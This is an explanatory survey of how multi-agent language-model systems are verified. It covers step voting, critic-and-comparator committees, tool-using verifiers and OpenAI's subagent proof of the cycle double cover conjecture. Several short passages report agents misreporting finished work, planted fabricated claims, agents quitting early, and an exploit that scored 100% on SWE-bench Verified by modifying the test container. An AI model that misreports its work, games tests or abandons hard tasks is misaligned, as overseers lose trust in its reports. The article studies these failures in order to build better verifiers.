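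| Checkers per side | One call per move | Voting with a lead of three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

Voting nearly always worked with 14 or 16 checkers a side and never with 15. If errors were spread evenly, success would have fallen steadily as the puzzle got longer. Most moves had almost no errors, but with 15 a side the model got a few of them wrong more than half the time, which more votes can't fix. In those cases it usually chose the right move but miscounted a long row of identical checkers when writing out the new position.

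The proposed remedy, LEAD, first samples single moves and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system pools these predictions in a vote. With 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right half the time when it started from that position, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Splitting the task into single moves had removed context that the model could have used to avoid the error.

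LEAD used five to six times as many tokens as ordinary voting on that puzzle. It also relies on the first samples disagreeing when a move is hard. With 17 checkers a side, GPT-5.2's first samples often agreed on a wrong move, and the researchers had to raise the number of first samples to 70. Different models struggled with different moves, so mixing models might also help avoid unanimous errors, though Pushkin and Abbé didn't test this.

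Meyerson and colleagues write that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail. They suggest rewording the prompt between samples so that one unlucky phrasing doesn't produce the same error every time. Rewording might help a model that misreads a list, but it's less clear that it would help one that can't count a row of checkers.

MAKER's developers are optimistic about how far the approach extends. They distinguish execution (following a plan) from insight (coming up with one), and MAKER tests only execution. To cover both, they propose making the division of a task a separate step, in which some agents suggest ways to split the problem and others vote on them. In a first test, a system like this multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and pairs of six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy. However, multiplication has a standard decomposition that any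 model has seen many times, so this is weak evidence about problems where finding the right split is the hard part. The developers call it an open question whether some important tasks can't be split this way at all.

### Choosing steps by committee

In most long tasks, several next steps would be acceptable and nobody has a list of them. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Systems as Boosting Weak Reasoning Models*, analyse a committee of model calls for this situation. The committee works on a partial solution, such as a half-finished proof or program, and repeats four operations:

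1. Generators propose N candidates for the next step.
2. Critics judge each candidate separately, and the system discards any candidate that a critic rejects.
3. Comparators look at the remaining candidates in pairs and vote for the better one.
4. The system applies the candidate that wins the most pairings.

A step is good if it brings the solution closer and a correct solution is still reachable. Coverage is the probability that at least one of the N candidate steps is good.

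Even if most of a generator's steps are good, a selector may be unable to learn to spot the bad ones just by watching what the generator proposes. The paper proves this with a simple example in which one of a hundred doors leads to a trap. The generator picks doors at random, so 99% of its proposals are good. But it picks the trapped door as often as any other, wherever the trap is, so even a million proposals give no information about which door to avoid.

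A critic that must never reject a good door can't reject any door, because each one is safe in 99 of the 100 possible cases. A comparator does no better, because it gets the same evidence whether the trap is behind door 3 or door 7, so it can't tell which of the two to prefer. In the terms used for judges, t equals f, as in the lottery experiment. Voting doesn't help either, since the votes are spread evenly over all the doors. Each choice stays 99% reliable however many samples the system draws, and a chain of 100 such choices succeeds 37% of the time.

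The selector therefore needs other information, such as the results of running the code or checking its types. The proof doesn't rule out that a language model already has some of this information. A model trained on a lot of code may recognise a bug without running the code.

A reliable check of the finished answer isn't enough either. A completed Sudoku is easy to check, but to know whether the digit you just wrote still allows a solution, you may have to solve the rest of the puzzle. Sunkaraneni and colleagues use satisfiability, the logic problem behind the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to prove the general result that deciding whether a partial solution can still be completed is as hard as the original problem.

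### The amplification bound

If critics and comparators do have some information, the committee can turn it into high reliability. Let C be the coverage at each step, f the probability that a critic accepts a bad candidate, and ½ + σ the probability that a comparator prefers a good candidate to a bad one. Assume for now that critics never reject a good candidate. With m critics per candidate and r comparisons per pair, a task of at most L steps fails with a probability of no more than

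L × [(1 − C) + N² f<sup>m</sup> exp(−2rσ²)]

The first term in the brackets covers steps where no good candidate appeared, and the second covers bad candidates that won. A bad candidate gets past all m critics with probability f<sup>m</sup>, and then a good candidate fails to beat it in r comparisons with probability at most exp(−2rσ²). There are fewer than N² pairs of a good and a bad candidate. If every good candidate beats every bad one, the overall winner must be good, because a bad candidate can only have beaten other bad ones. Adding up the steps gives the factor L without assuming that the steps are independent.

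Suppose a task has 100 steps with eight candidates each, each critic misses half of all bad candidates, and comparators are right 70% of the time. With 51 comparisons per pair and ten critics, the chance that a bad candidate wins in at least one step is at most 11%. With twenty critics, it is at most 0.01%. As with MAKER, the number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

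The bound assumes that critics err independently on the same candidate, but judges often don't. It also weakens if critics sometimes reject good candidates. Twenty independent critics that each reject 1% of good candidates would together discard about 18% of them. No selector can reduce the first term, because more samples don't help if the generator never proposes a good step in some situations. Galanti (2026), in *Agentic Systems as Boosting*, recommends a more capable or more varied set of generators instead.

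### Eight patches from a small model

The researchers tested the committee on the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified, using GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, in every role. For each issue, the committee chose once among eight finished patches and never judged a partial one. The experiment is therefore closer to best-of-N with an elaborate verifier, and it doesn't test the argument about chains.

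A single run of the model resolved 67.0% of the issues. The committee resolved 76.4%, which beat a single attempt by GPT-5.4 mini and matched single attempts by two much stronger models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking. Some newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored above 80%. The committee could not have reached that level by choosing better among its eight patches, because only 79.0% of the issues had a correct patch among them. In 105 of its 118 failures, none of the eight patches was correct, and in the other 13 it picked a wrong patch over a correct one.

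Selecting among the eight patches added 8.0 points rather than 9.4, because the patches came from separate runs that resolved 68.4% on average.

Most of this came from the comparators. They compared each pair of patches in both orders, and a patch won only if they preferred it both times, which guards against favouring whichever comes first. Comparators alone reached 75.8%, and adding the critics resolved three more issues. Requiring all five critics to approve a patch lost two of those three. The prompts gave both kinds of judge the issue text and the patches but no test results, so they had to assess the patches by reading the code.

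The researchers estimate that eight patches cost $0.90 per issue, or about 11 cents each. The choice of judges changed the total as follows.

| Judges | Cost per issue | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None, random patch | $0.90 | 68.4% |
| 1 comparison per pair | $0.97 | 75.5% |
| 3 comparisons per pair | $1.10 | 76.2% |
| 5 critics, 5 comparisons per pair | $1.37 | 76.1% |
| 15 comparisons per pair | $1.85 | 75.9% |

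The full committee therefore cost about twelve times as much as one attempt by the same model. Nearly all the improvement came with the first seven cents of judging, and going from three comparisons to fifteen didn't help. The bound predicts that extra comparisons keep reducing errors, so the comparators were probably repeating the same mistakes.

### Where the committee fails

The same method gave uneven results with other generators and tasks. The table shows some of these results. Each problem had eight candidates, except the formal proofs, which had five. The software results use only comparators.

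| Task | Generator | Average candidate | Committee | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder MATH problems | Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% |
| Hard formal proofs | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 19.5% | 25.0% | 32.3% |

On the Gemma patches, the committee did slightly worse than taking the first patch, which resolved 61.8%. Differences in what the judges could recognise explain part of the pattern. On the maths problems, a critic accepted 94% of correct answers and 31% of wrong ones. On software patches, a critic based on Qwen3.6-27B accepted 94% of the correct ones and 96% of the wrong ones, so its approval did not help to tell them apart. With access to the code repository, that model's comparators recovered 40% of the gap between an average patch and coverage, up from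 24% without it.

Judges can also lower the success rate when they select for the wrong quality. In CommonGen, a model has to write text that contains certain concepts. The committee lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%, apparently because the comparators chose some texts that left a concept out.

When a program can do the checking, it is usually the better choice. The formal proofs in the table were written in Lean, but the judges didn't see whether Lean accepted them. Checking the candidates with Lean would have found a correct proof whenever there was one, for a success rate of 32.3%. On Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, the committee raised success from 59.5% to 99.0%, but a simple plan checker reached the same rate on the same candidates with less than a sixth of the tokens.

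## Verifiers that use tools to judge long tasks

The committee's judges assessed patches by reading the code, and a patch at least contains every change the agent proposes. Many long tasks don't produce such a complete record. An agent may work for hours and finish with a one-line message, while the evidence of whether it succeeded is spread across the files it changed, the log of its actions, and the state of the databases or websites it used.

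*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an assistant to track February spending and update a savings report. The agent replies "Done—report updated" after 51 logged events. The saved report gives the month's Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data the agent retrieved shows $1,832.48. A verifier has to read both the report and the log to find this error.

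The researchers tested verifiers on 100 runs of a personal-assistant agent, for which people had judged 2,586 separate requirements. They scored each verifier by F1, which is high only if the verifier finds most of the unmet requirements and raises few false objections. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, a judge given only the agent's final reply scored 0.65. The researchers' verifier, Sauron, can search the log and the final state, and scored 0.96.

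In other runs, they planted faults such as fabricated claims or actions that had no effect, and paired each faulty run with a clean one.

| Verifier | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that sees the final reply | 51% | 68% |
| Same judge with the full log | 84% | 13% |
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |

When the judge saw only the final reply, it flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. Giving it the log helped a lot, but it still did worse than chance on actions that had silently failed, presumably because only the final state showed that nothing had changed.

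Sauron also checks its own observations. Its investigator must attach a source to every claim. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model call is given only the claim and the cited passage, and judges whether the passage supports the claim. In a smaller test, removing all claim checking lowered F1 by 0.03 and cost by 40%. Removing access to the log lowered F1 by 0.15, so having the evidence mattered more than checking the verifier's reading of it.

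### An evaluator that opens the application

In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness that builds complete web applications over several hours. The design began with two subagents, a generator and an evaluator. It was inspired by generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Anthropic later added a third subagent, the planner.

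OE Global's *Anthropic details multi-agent harness for long-running applications*, a forum summary, explains how the harness divides work among three agents. The planner turns a short prompt into a detailed specification. The generator builds the features in stages. The evaluator tests the running application with Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser from code, and gives feedback against set criteria. It can therefore find a button that does nothing, which a reader of the code might miss. Files carry information between sessions, so a new one can continue the work.

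For criteria that concern taste, Anthropic replaced questions like "is this design good?" with more concrete ones that a model could grade. The evaluator is separate from the generator, as in Aletheia, because agents that graded their own work consistently overrated mediocre results. Anthropic also tuned the evaluator to be sceptical.

According to a Russian-language summary of Anthropic's post, *Harness design for long-running application development*, the harness produced much better applications than a single agent but cost more than 20 times as much. The examples were a retro game maker and a browser-based music studio. The same budget would also pay for twenty independent attempts, or for one agent to work much longer, so we can't tell from a comparison with a single run how much the evaluator contributed.

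The right design also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that a harness encodes assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these can become outdated. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's harness restarted it with a fresh context. Anthropic had to reconsider these restarts when it moved the same harness to Claude Opus 4.5.

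### When ten candidates agree

If several agents attempt the same task, their disagreements suggest what to check. In *VERIHARNESS*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how far disagreements can guide checking. They had Claude Opus 4.8 make ten attempts at each task in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, law and consulting work. They then compared the attempts on 1,692 specific points, such as a figure the answer should state.

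All ten candidates agreed on 917 of these points, and the shared answer was wrong 34% of the time. On the other 775, at least one candidate was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time. Voting would therefore get about 720 points wrong. A judge that always chose the best available answer could correct about 210 of these, but none of the ten candidates gave a correct answer for the rest.

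VeriHarness has a separate subagent for each kind of error. Suppose a task asks for a company's 2025 revenue according to its final report. Two candidates give $100 million, citing a draft, and a third gives $120 million, citing the final version.

1. The disagreement resolver looks for evidence that distinguishes the competing answers. It checks the version history, finds that the final report replaced the draft, and supports 120 million.
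2. The consensus challenger looks for mistakes in what all the candidates share, including requirements they all overlooked. It checks the source and finds that the currency is euros.
3. An adjudicator reads both sets of findings in a fresh context, chooses the best candidate to start from, and corrects it to 120 million euros. It lists anything the evidence couldn't settle.

The resolver and the challenger work at the same time, without access to each other's notes. Both can read and search files, run code, and consult 18 "skills", each a short guide to what tends to go wrong in a given kind of document. All the subagents use the same model that produced the candidates, and none has access to the benchmark's answers or marking criteria.

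The researchers tested VeriHarness on five benchmarks that involve reports, spreadsheets, code and other files. The table gives average scores, with ten candidates per task.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average candidate | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| One judge with the same tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing a candidate | 51.6 | 53.7 |
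| VeriHarness, choosing and revising | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten candidates | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Tools alone accounted for about half of the gain from choosing among candidates, and the skills and the division into roles accounted for the rest. Even so, VeriHarness recovered only about 30% of the gap between an average candidate and the best of the ten.

With Opus, the full system scored 56.1. The score fell to 54.3 without the challenger, 53.8 without the skills and 52.6 without the resolver. Putting the resolver and challenger in one context lowered it only to 55.3, so keeping them separate helped less than the skills did.

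Shared errors were still the hardest to fix. When all ten candidates for an APEX-Agents task gave the same answers, choosing among them gained almost nothing, and the challenger often missed the mistake too. In about 70% of the shared errors it missed, the challenger had confirmed a correct intermediate result, but the mistake came in a later step. It never rejected a shared claim that was right, however.

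Checking was cheap compared with generating. Generating about 26,000 candidates cost over $100,000, or roughly $40 for each set of ten. Choosing a candidate cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Opus, and revision cost about three times as much.

### Rules about what counts as evidence

A verifier with tools can still misuse what it finds, for instance by treating the agent's own report as proof. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, try to prevent this with fixed rules. Six subagents break a candidate into claims, write requirements, challenge those requirements, propose checks, run them, and review the results. An ordinary program then calculates the verdict, so no model can simply declare that a candidate passes. The main rules are:

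- The subagent that writes the requirements for the final result sees only the task and some information about the starting files. The candidate therefore can't redefine success as, say, passing the tests it was given.
- A log entry can't settle a requirement about the finished work. A check has to inspect or run what the agent delivered.
- Only conclusive evidence, such as a working counterexample, can refute a claim. Weaker evidence can support one, but the verdict then stops short of "verified".
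- A crash, a timeout or a missing tool never counts as a pass.

The researchers tested Agent-as-a-Verifier on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks with five recorded attempts each. Verifiers could differ only on the 36 tasks that had both successful and failed attempts. Agent-as-a-Verifier chose a successful attempt on 30 of them. *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, which scores the written record of each attempt, did so on 24 with the same model and on about 28 in its best published configuration.

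The scoring may favour the new system. It counts a task as correct if any of the attempts tied for first place succeeded, and a system with five possible verdicts will produce more ties than one with fine-grained scores. A user would have to pick one of the tied attempts, and might pick a failed one. The lead over the best configuration is only two tasks, so the extra ties could matter.

The six failures also show where the rules stop helping. In two, the verifier approved a failed attempt after comparing it with material the agent had produced, such as a database the agent had repaired. In another two, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read the task too literally. One task named three software libraries, and the verifier rejected a program for also loading one of Python's standard modules. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check. A stronger model corrected some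 mistakes on other attempts but repeated the errors with the repaired database and the extra module.

The system can also check an agent's claims while the agent works, and on two of the three benchmarks below, it can make the agent keep working if it tries to stop too early. With these checks, the same agent solved more tasks on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent alone | With the verifier |
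|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, public problems | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym, a subset | 50 | 37 | 45 |

On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by about 10<sup>−15</sup>, too little for a numerical test to detect. The verifier refuted the answer by mathematical argument, and the agent then found the right one.

The researchers ran each task only once with the verifier and once without it. Across the three benchmarks, the agent solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and 9 only without it. This difference is unlikely to be chance, although no single benchmark is large enough to be convincing. The verifier also made runs take about ten times as long. An agent that used the same amount of computing for further attempts might have improved too, but the researchers leave that comparison to future work.

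### Judging an agent by its screenshots

Some agents work by clicking and typing in a web browser, so much of the evidence of what they did is in screenshots. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for these agents called the Universal Verifier. It writes its marking criteria before it sees the run, because a model that writes and applies criteria in one step tends to fit them to what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. Some older verifiers put all the screenshots into one prompt or look only at the last few, and both methods can miss a brief but important event.

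The verifier gives one score for how well the agent worked and a separate verdict on whether the user got what they wanted. An agent blocked by a login page it has no password for can get a high score but fail the verdict. A further pass checks for actions the user didn't request, such as adding an extra item to a shopping basket.

The researchers compared its verdicts on the outcome with human verdicts on 140 runs judged by Microsoft's experts and 106 judged by people working for the company Browserbase. They also tested two earlier verifiers, WebVoyager and WebJudge, with both their original models and GPT-5.2.

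| Verifier | Model | True accepts, Microsoft | False accepts, Microsoft | True accepts, Browserbase | False accepts, Browserbase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 76% | 45% | 88% | 60% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 56% | 10% | 82% | 28% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 67% | 22% | 88% | 40% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 43% | 7% | 71% | 26% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 68% | 1% | 69% | 8% |

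In its headline result, the paper compares the new verifier's near-zero false-accept rate with rates of at least 45% for WebVoyager and 22% for WebJudge. Those two figures come from running the older verifiers on older models. On Microsoft's runs, switching to GPT-5.2 alone cut WebVoyager's rate to 10%, most of the way to the new verifier's 1%. But with GPT-5.2 the older verifiers also rejected many more successful runs, so much of the change came from their becoming stricter overall.

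The ratio of true to false accepts accounts for this, and it supports the researchers' conclusion that design mattered more than the model. On the Browserbase runs, the newer model raised the ratio from 1.5 to 2.9 for WebVoyager and from 2.2 to 2.7 for WebJudge, while the Universal Verifier's ratio was 8.6. The Browserbase runs are also a fairer test, because the researchers had used Microsoft's runs to guide the design. Microsoft's set contains only about 60 failed runs, so one more false accept would more than double the 1% rate.

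The researchers measured agreement between the verifier and people using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The verifier scored 0.58 against the Browserbase judgments, while people scored 0.53 to 0.57 against one another. People often disagreed about whether a run had succeeded, so matching human agreement is a modest standard here. When they saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed about 17% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed real failures they had missed, or they may have been swayed by the written argument.

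A stricter verifier can greatly change a benchmark's results. On the WebVoyager benchmark, Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, completed 75% of the tasks according to the benchmark's own verifier, but only 38% according to the Universal Verifier.

### Models that write their own tests

Running a program to check a result takes much less compute than sending an agent to investigate it, but someone has to write the program. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this. A model receives a task and its environment and writes a program that should accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one. The researchers then run the program on solutions that the model hasn't seen. The 222 tasks have 4,993 such solutions in total, including correct solutions that use unusual methods, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the program.

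The programs were much better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones. Across 19 models, they rejected 79% to 96% of wrong solutions and accepted 21% to 70% of correct ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, rejecting 95% of wrong solutions and accepting 67% of correct ones.

Most of the wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected everything. In a separate batch of programs by GPT-6 Astra, about a third rejected everything, and they produced more than 90% of the wrongful rejections. So if one of its programs accepted anything, it probably accepted most correct solutions. Testing the programs on a single solution known to be correct would expose most of the useless programs, but a new task often comes without one.

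The researchers traced some of these failures to programs that enforced conditions the task never set. One program for a bank's customer-service task rejected all nine correct solutions that used a harmless query, because its list of permitted operations left that query out. The model had tested the program on a solution that didn't include the query, and the test failed for an unrelated reason that the model never resolved. In other cases the tests passed because the model's own solutions were based on the same mistaken assumption as its program.

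*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent such errors with a harness for writing verifiers. The harness first lists the evidence that the finished verifier will have access to. If that evidence includes a conversation, the model writing the verifier can also consult a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and law, which cover obligations that a task may not mention. Finally, the harness gives the model nine short principles, such as judging results rather than methods and making each check as loose as possible while still catching wrong solutions. When a log and a database disagree, the verifier should rely on the database, because an agent can write that it cancelled a booking without doing so.

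With GLM-5.2 as the model, Veritas agreed with the official verdicts more closely than seven general-purpose harnesses did on all four benchmarks that run candidates. The comparison uses kappa and counts a missing verdict as an error.

| Benchmark | Best general-purpose harness | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.39 | 0.47 |
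| TB-Science | 0.47 | 0.55 |

These leads are small, and most configurations had only one run. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own Codex CLI did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where a comparison was possible. The programs Veritas wrote were still too strict, accepting only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench.

The principles mattered most on τ²-bench. Without them, agreement fell from 0.79 to 0.25, while the same coding agent with none of the additions reached 0.56. The extra information about rules and evidence had led the model to write more checks and therefore reject more correct solutions.

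Official tests written by people tend to have the opposite fault and pass work that should fail. The Veritas paper cites an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks, because the tests ran in a container that the agent could modify. Yin and colleagues excluded 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

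### Fixed rules and model judgement

Some requirements are precise enough for a program to check, and relying on a model to check them can cause serious errors. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), Zhang, Huang and Qiu studied agents that configure computer networks. Each agent controls one router, so none can see whether a change worked across the whole network. Their system, EvidenceNet, collects readings from all the relevant routers into a dossier and decides whether the job is finished.

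The researchers took six sound dossiers and made four altered copies of each. Each copy had a different flaw: an outdated reading, a reading from an unauthorised command, a reading that a later reading contradicted, or a summary presented as raw output. Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, then judged every dossier three times.

| Verifier | Sound dossiers accepted | Altered dossiers rejected |
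|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex Spark | 6 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| Simple rule checker | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |

Both models accepted every dossier all three times, so a vote would have changed nothing. The rule checker scored perfectly, but the researchers wrote it for exactly these four defects, and it would miss a fifth kind. The test shows that rules are reliable for defects someone has already described, and that small models can miss such defects completely.

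Stronger models with narrower questions may not need the rules as much. Sauron uses a program to compare exact values and a model to judge claims that need interpretation. When Sanayei and colleagues had the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make the exact comparisons too, accuracy didn't change. But GPT-5.6 Sol was comparing one claim with one passage, while the smaller models had to find the defect in a whole dossier. A program is still cheaper to run for exact comparisons and gives the same answer every time.

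Questions about what a requirement means are harder to turn into rules. Sauron disagreed with people on 65 of the 2,586 requirements, and 62 of those disagreements were about how to read the requirement. Sauron usually took the wording more literally than the people did. Someone writing a rule would have to choose one reading in advance, and the rule could easily repeat the mistake of the bank program that rejected a harmless query.

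Models can help turn their own past mistakes into more specific checks. Zhang, Han and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 study VeriHarness's failures on practice tasks and write new skills. Adding these skills to the human-written library raised scores on unseen tasks by 6.8 points on APEX-Agents and 3.7 on a spreadsheet benchmark. Of the 95 checks in the resulting libraries, 48 made a general human instruction concrete, for example by adding a script or limiting it to one type of document. In one, the verifier reads the years in a growth rate's label and confirms that the formula uses the matching columns. The model needed the benchmark's marks to learn these checks, so someone still had to identify the errors first.

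## Sixty-four agents on one conjecture

VeriHarness and Agent-as-a-Verifier decide in advance what each subagent will do. In July 2026, OpenAI left most of those decisions to the model. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol one long prompt and up to 64 subagents, using a multi-agent setting called Ultra. The system proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known open problem about networks.

### The conjecture

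A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines called edges. A cycle is a loop of edges that doesn't pass through any point more than once. A cycle double cover is a list of cycles that together use every edge exactly twice. For example, the outlines of a cube's six faces form a cycle double cover, because each edge borders two faces.

A bridge is an edge that is the only connection between two parts of a graph. No cycle can cross a bridge, because there is no other way back, so a graph with a bridge can't have a cycle double cover. The conjecture is that every other graph has one. Press reports called it 50 years old because several mathematicians posed it in the 1970s. But Zhang (2026), in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, cites a 1987 letter from the mathematician Bill Tutte as evidence that it is at least 80 years old. Mathematicians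 had proved many special cases, including every bridgeless graph that you can draw on paper without crossing edges.

### The prompt

OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”* begins with exact definitions and the statement to prove. It specifies details such as that two edges may join the same pair of points, which leaves little room for the kind of misreading that spoiled many of Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems. It then lists results that would not count, including proofs for special classes of graphs, reductions to another unproved conjecture, and computer checks up to a fixed size.

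The model also had to assume that a complete proof exists. It could search the web for background and standard theorems, but not to find a solution or check whether the problem was open. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland explains that most of the prompt is meant to make the model put in the necessary effort. Many mathematicians have found that models otherwise try to avoid hard problems by citing earlier failures.

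This assumption would be risky if the conjecture were false. Every candidate proof would be wrong, and a system that may stop only when its verifier accepts a proof would keep running until the verifier accepted a wrong one or someone switched the system off.

Under OpenAI's instructions, most subagents act as generators. A root agent starts them on very different approaches, such as algebraic reformulations, induction on the structure of the graph, and drawings of the graph on surfaces. It doesn't tell most of them which approach looks best, because that might lead them all to the same attractive but incomplete idea. The subagents exchange ideas only when each approach has gone far enough to show its strengths and gaps. Every subagent has to return something concrete, such as a lemma or a counterexample, and the root agent rejects reports that include an unproved step labeled "routine".

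Other subagents act as verifiers and try to refute every candidate proof, using a list of seven likely mistakes. For example, a proof might count a route that repeats an edge as a cycle, create a bridge while simplifying a graph, or rely on a statement equivalent to the conjecture itself. A specific list like this probably helps more than a general request to find errors, but it covers only mistakes someone anticipated. The verifiers also run on the same model as the generators, so they may miss the same errors.

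The root agent handles selection both during the search and at the end. It keeps a register of approaches, grouped by their mathematical idea, and moves subagents from crowded approaches to neglected ones. If an approach depends on a missing lemma that is as hard as the whole conjecture, the root agent marks it as blocked and reopens it only if someone proposes a new mechanism. Spreading subagents across approaches resembles how AlphaEvolve keeps its database varied, except that here a language model judges which ideas are different. At the end, the root agent returns the first complete proof that the verifiers accept, as in resampling.

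The prompt's stopping rules are partly inconsistent. OpenAI asked for the strongest partial result if no proof survived, but elsewhere prohibited returning any partial result. It also told the system to spend at least eight hours before considering a return. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the system finished in just under an hour. The model could therefore disregard the eight-hour minimum, and the same may be true of the other instructions. The prompt shows how OpenAI wanted the team to work, which may differ from how it did work.

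### How the proof works

The proof is two pages long. It is enough to consider graphs in which exactly three edges meet at every point. In the 1970s, Kilpatrick and Jaeger independently showed that if a graph has no bridge, you can label every edge with a string of three bits, never 000, so that the labels at each point add up to 000. You add each bit separately, with 1 + 1 = 0, so the labels at one point might be 001, 010 and 011.

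OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* turns each edge's label into a pair of strings that differ by that label. At every point, each string must appear in exactly two of the three pairs or in none. The edges whose pairs contain a given string, such as 000, therefore form separate cycles, because two of them or none meet at each point. Each edge belongs to exactly two of these collections, one for each string in its pair, so the cycles from all eight strings form a cycle double cover.

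The condition is easy to meet at a single point. The edges with labels 001, 010 and 011 can take the pairs

{000, 001}, {001, 011} and {000, 011}

and adding the same string t to every entry gives another valid choice. The difficulty is that every edge has two ends, and both ends have to give it the same pair.

The proof treats the choice of t at each point as an unknown and writes the agreement between the two ends of each edge as linear equations. The last step, as presented in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (Geelen, 2026), shows that these equations have a solution. Such a system has no solution only if some of its equations add up to 0 = 1. But whenever the unknowns cancel, the other side of the sum counts certain edges once from each end, so the total is even. Even numbers are 0 in this arithmetic, so the sum can't be 0 = 1.

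The proof shows that eight collections of cycles are always enough, where each collection may contain many cycles. Scientific American reported this as eight cycles, but in a graph of ten points that are all joined to one another, every double cover needs at least nine. *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (Oum, 2026) lists several stronger conjectures that are still open, including one that five collections are always enough.

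Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, called the proof short and elementary and thought someone could have found it in the 1980s. He suspects that a mathematician who tried the most natural labelling would have seen it fail and moved on, while the model kept trying small variations. If he is right, persistence mattered more than any new theory, and one agent with enough time might also have found the proof.

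### Checking the proof and crediting its ideas

The proof was short enough for outside mathematicians to check quickly. Geelen finished his rewritten version by 20 July, and Oum followed in August with one suitable for advanced undergraduates. Carmesin confirms in *The cycle double cover theorem* that the proof is correct and lists three separate formalisations in Lean, one by OpenAI, one by Carmesin and two colleagues, and one of the core argument by Krystal Guo. The adversarial subagents were therefore right to accept this proof, but one correct acceptance is very little evidence of how often they accept wrong ones.

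According to The Decoder, Bloom complained that OpenAI's paper doesn't cite a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger. The main ideas go back at least to that paper, so a reader could think the model had invented the whole strategy. Bloom assumes the earlier work was a big influence, because models usually begin by looking up everything related to a problem.

The verifiers' list of mistakes does not include failing to credit earlier work. The omission may also have come later, when OpenAI used a different setup, its coding agent Codex with the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, to write the paper. The result did not depend on the missing reference, so a Lean check would not have caught the omission, and an expert checking the logic would have had no reason to notice it.

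### One agent, four and sixteen

It is hard to tell how much the team of subagents contributed. OpenAI has not published a run in which the same model worked on the conjecture alone, or a count of failed attempts. Bloom notes that AI companies try many open problems at once and report only the successes. A system with a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems would have a 63% chance of solving at least one, and that success would look as impressive as if the system had tried only that problem.

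The prompt may have come from a larger effort. It opens with the heading "Current task statement" and forbids searching for a solution to "this exact conjecture or benchmark", which suggests that OpenAI adapted a template. Some of its warnings, such as those about elegant reductions that lead nowhere, could well be lessons from earlier failures.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) does compare one agent with a team, but on benchmarks. Ultra runs four agents by default. According to OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), a primary agent delegates work to subagents, which run in parallel, and then combines their results. Two of the three benchmarks were described earlier. In the third, SEC-Bench Pro, agents must demonstrate security flaws in complex software. The last column gives the share of the single agent's failures that the team eliminated.

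| Benchmark | One agent | Four agents | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
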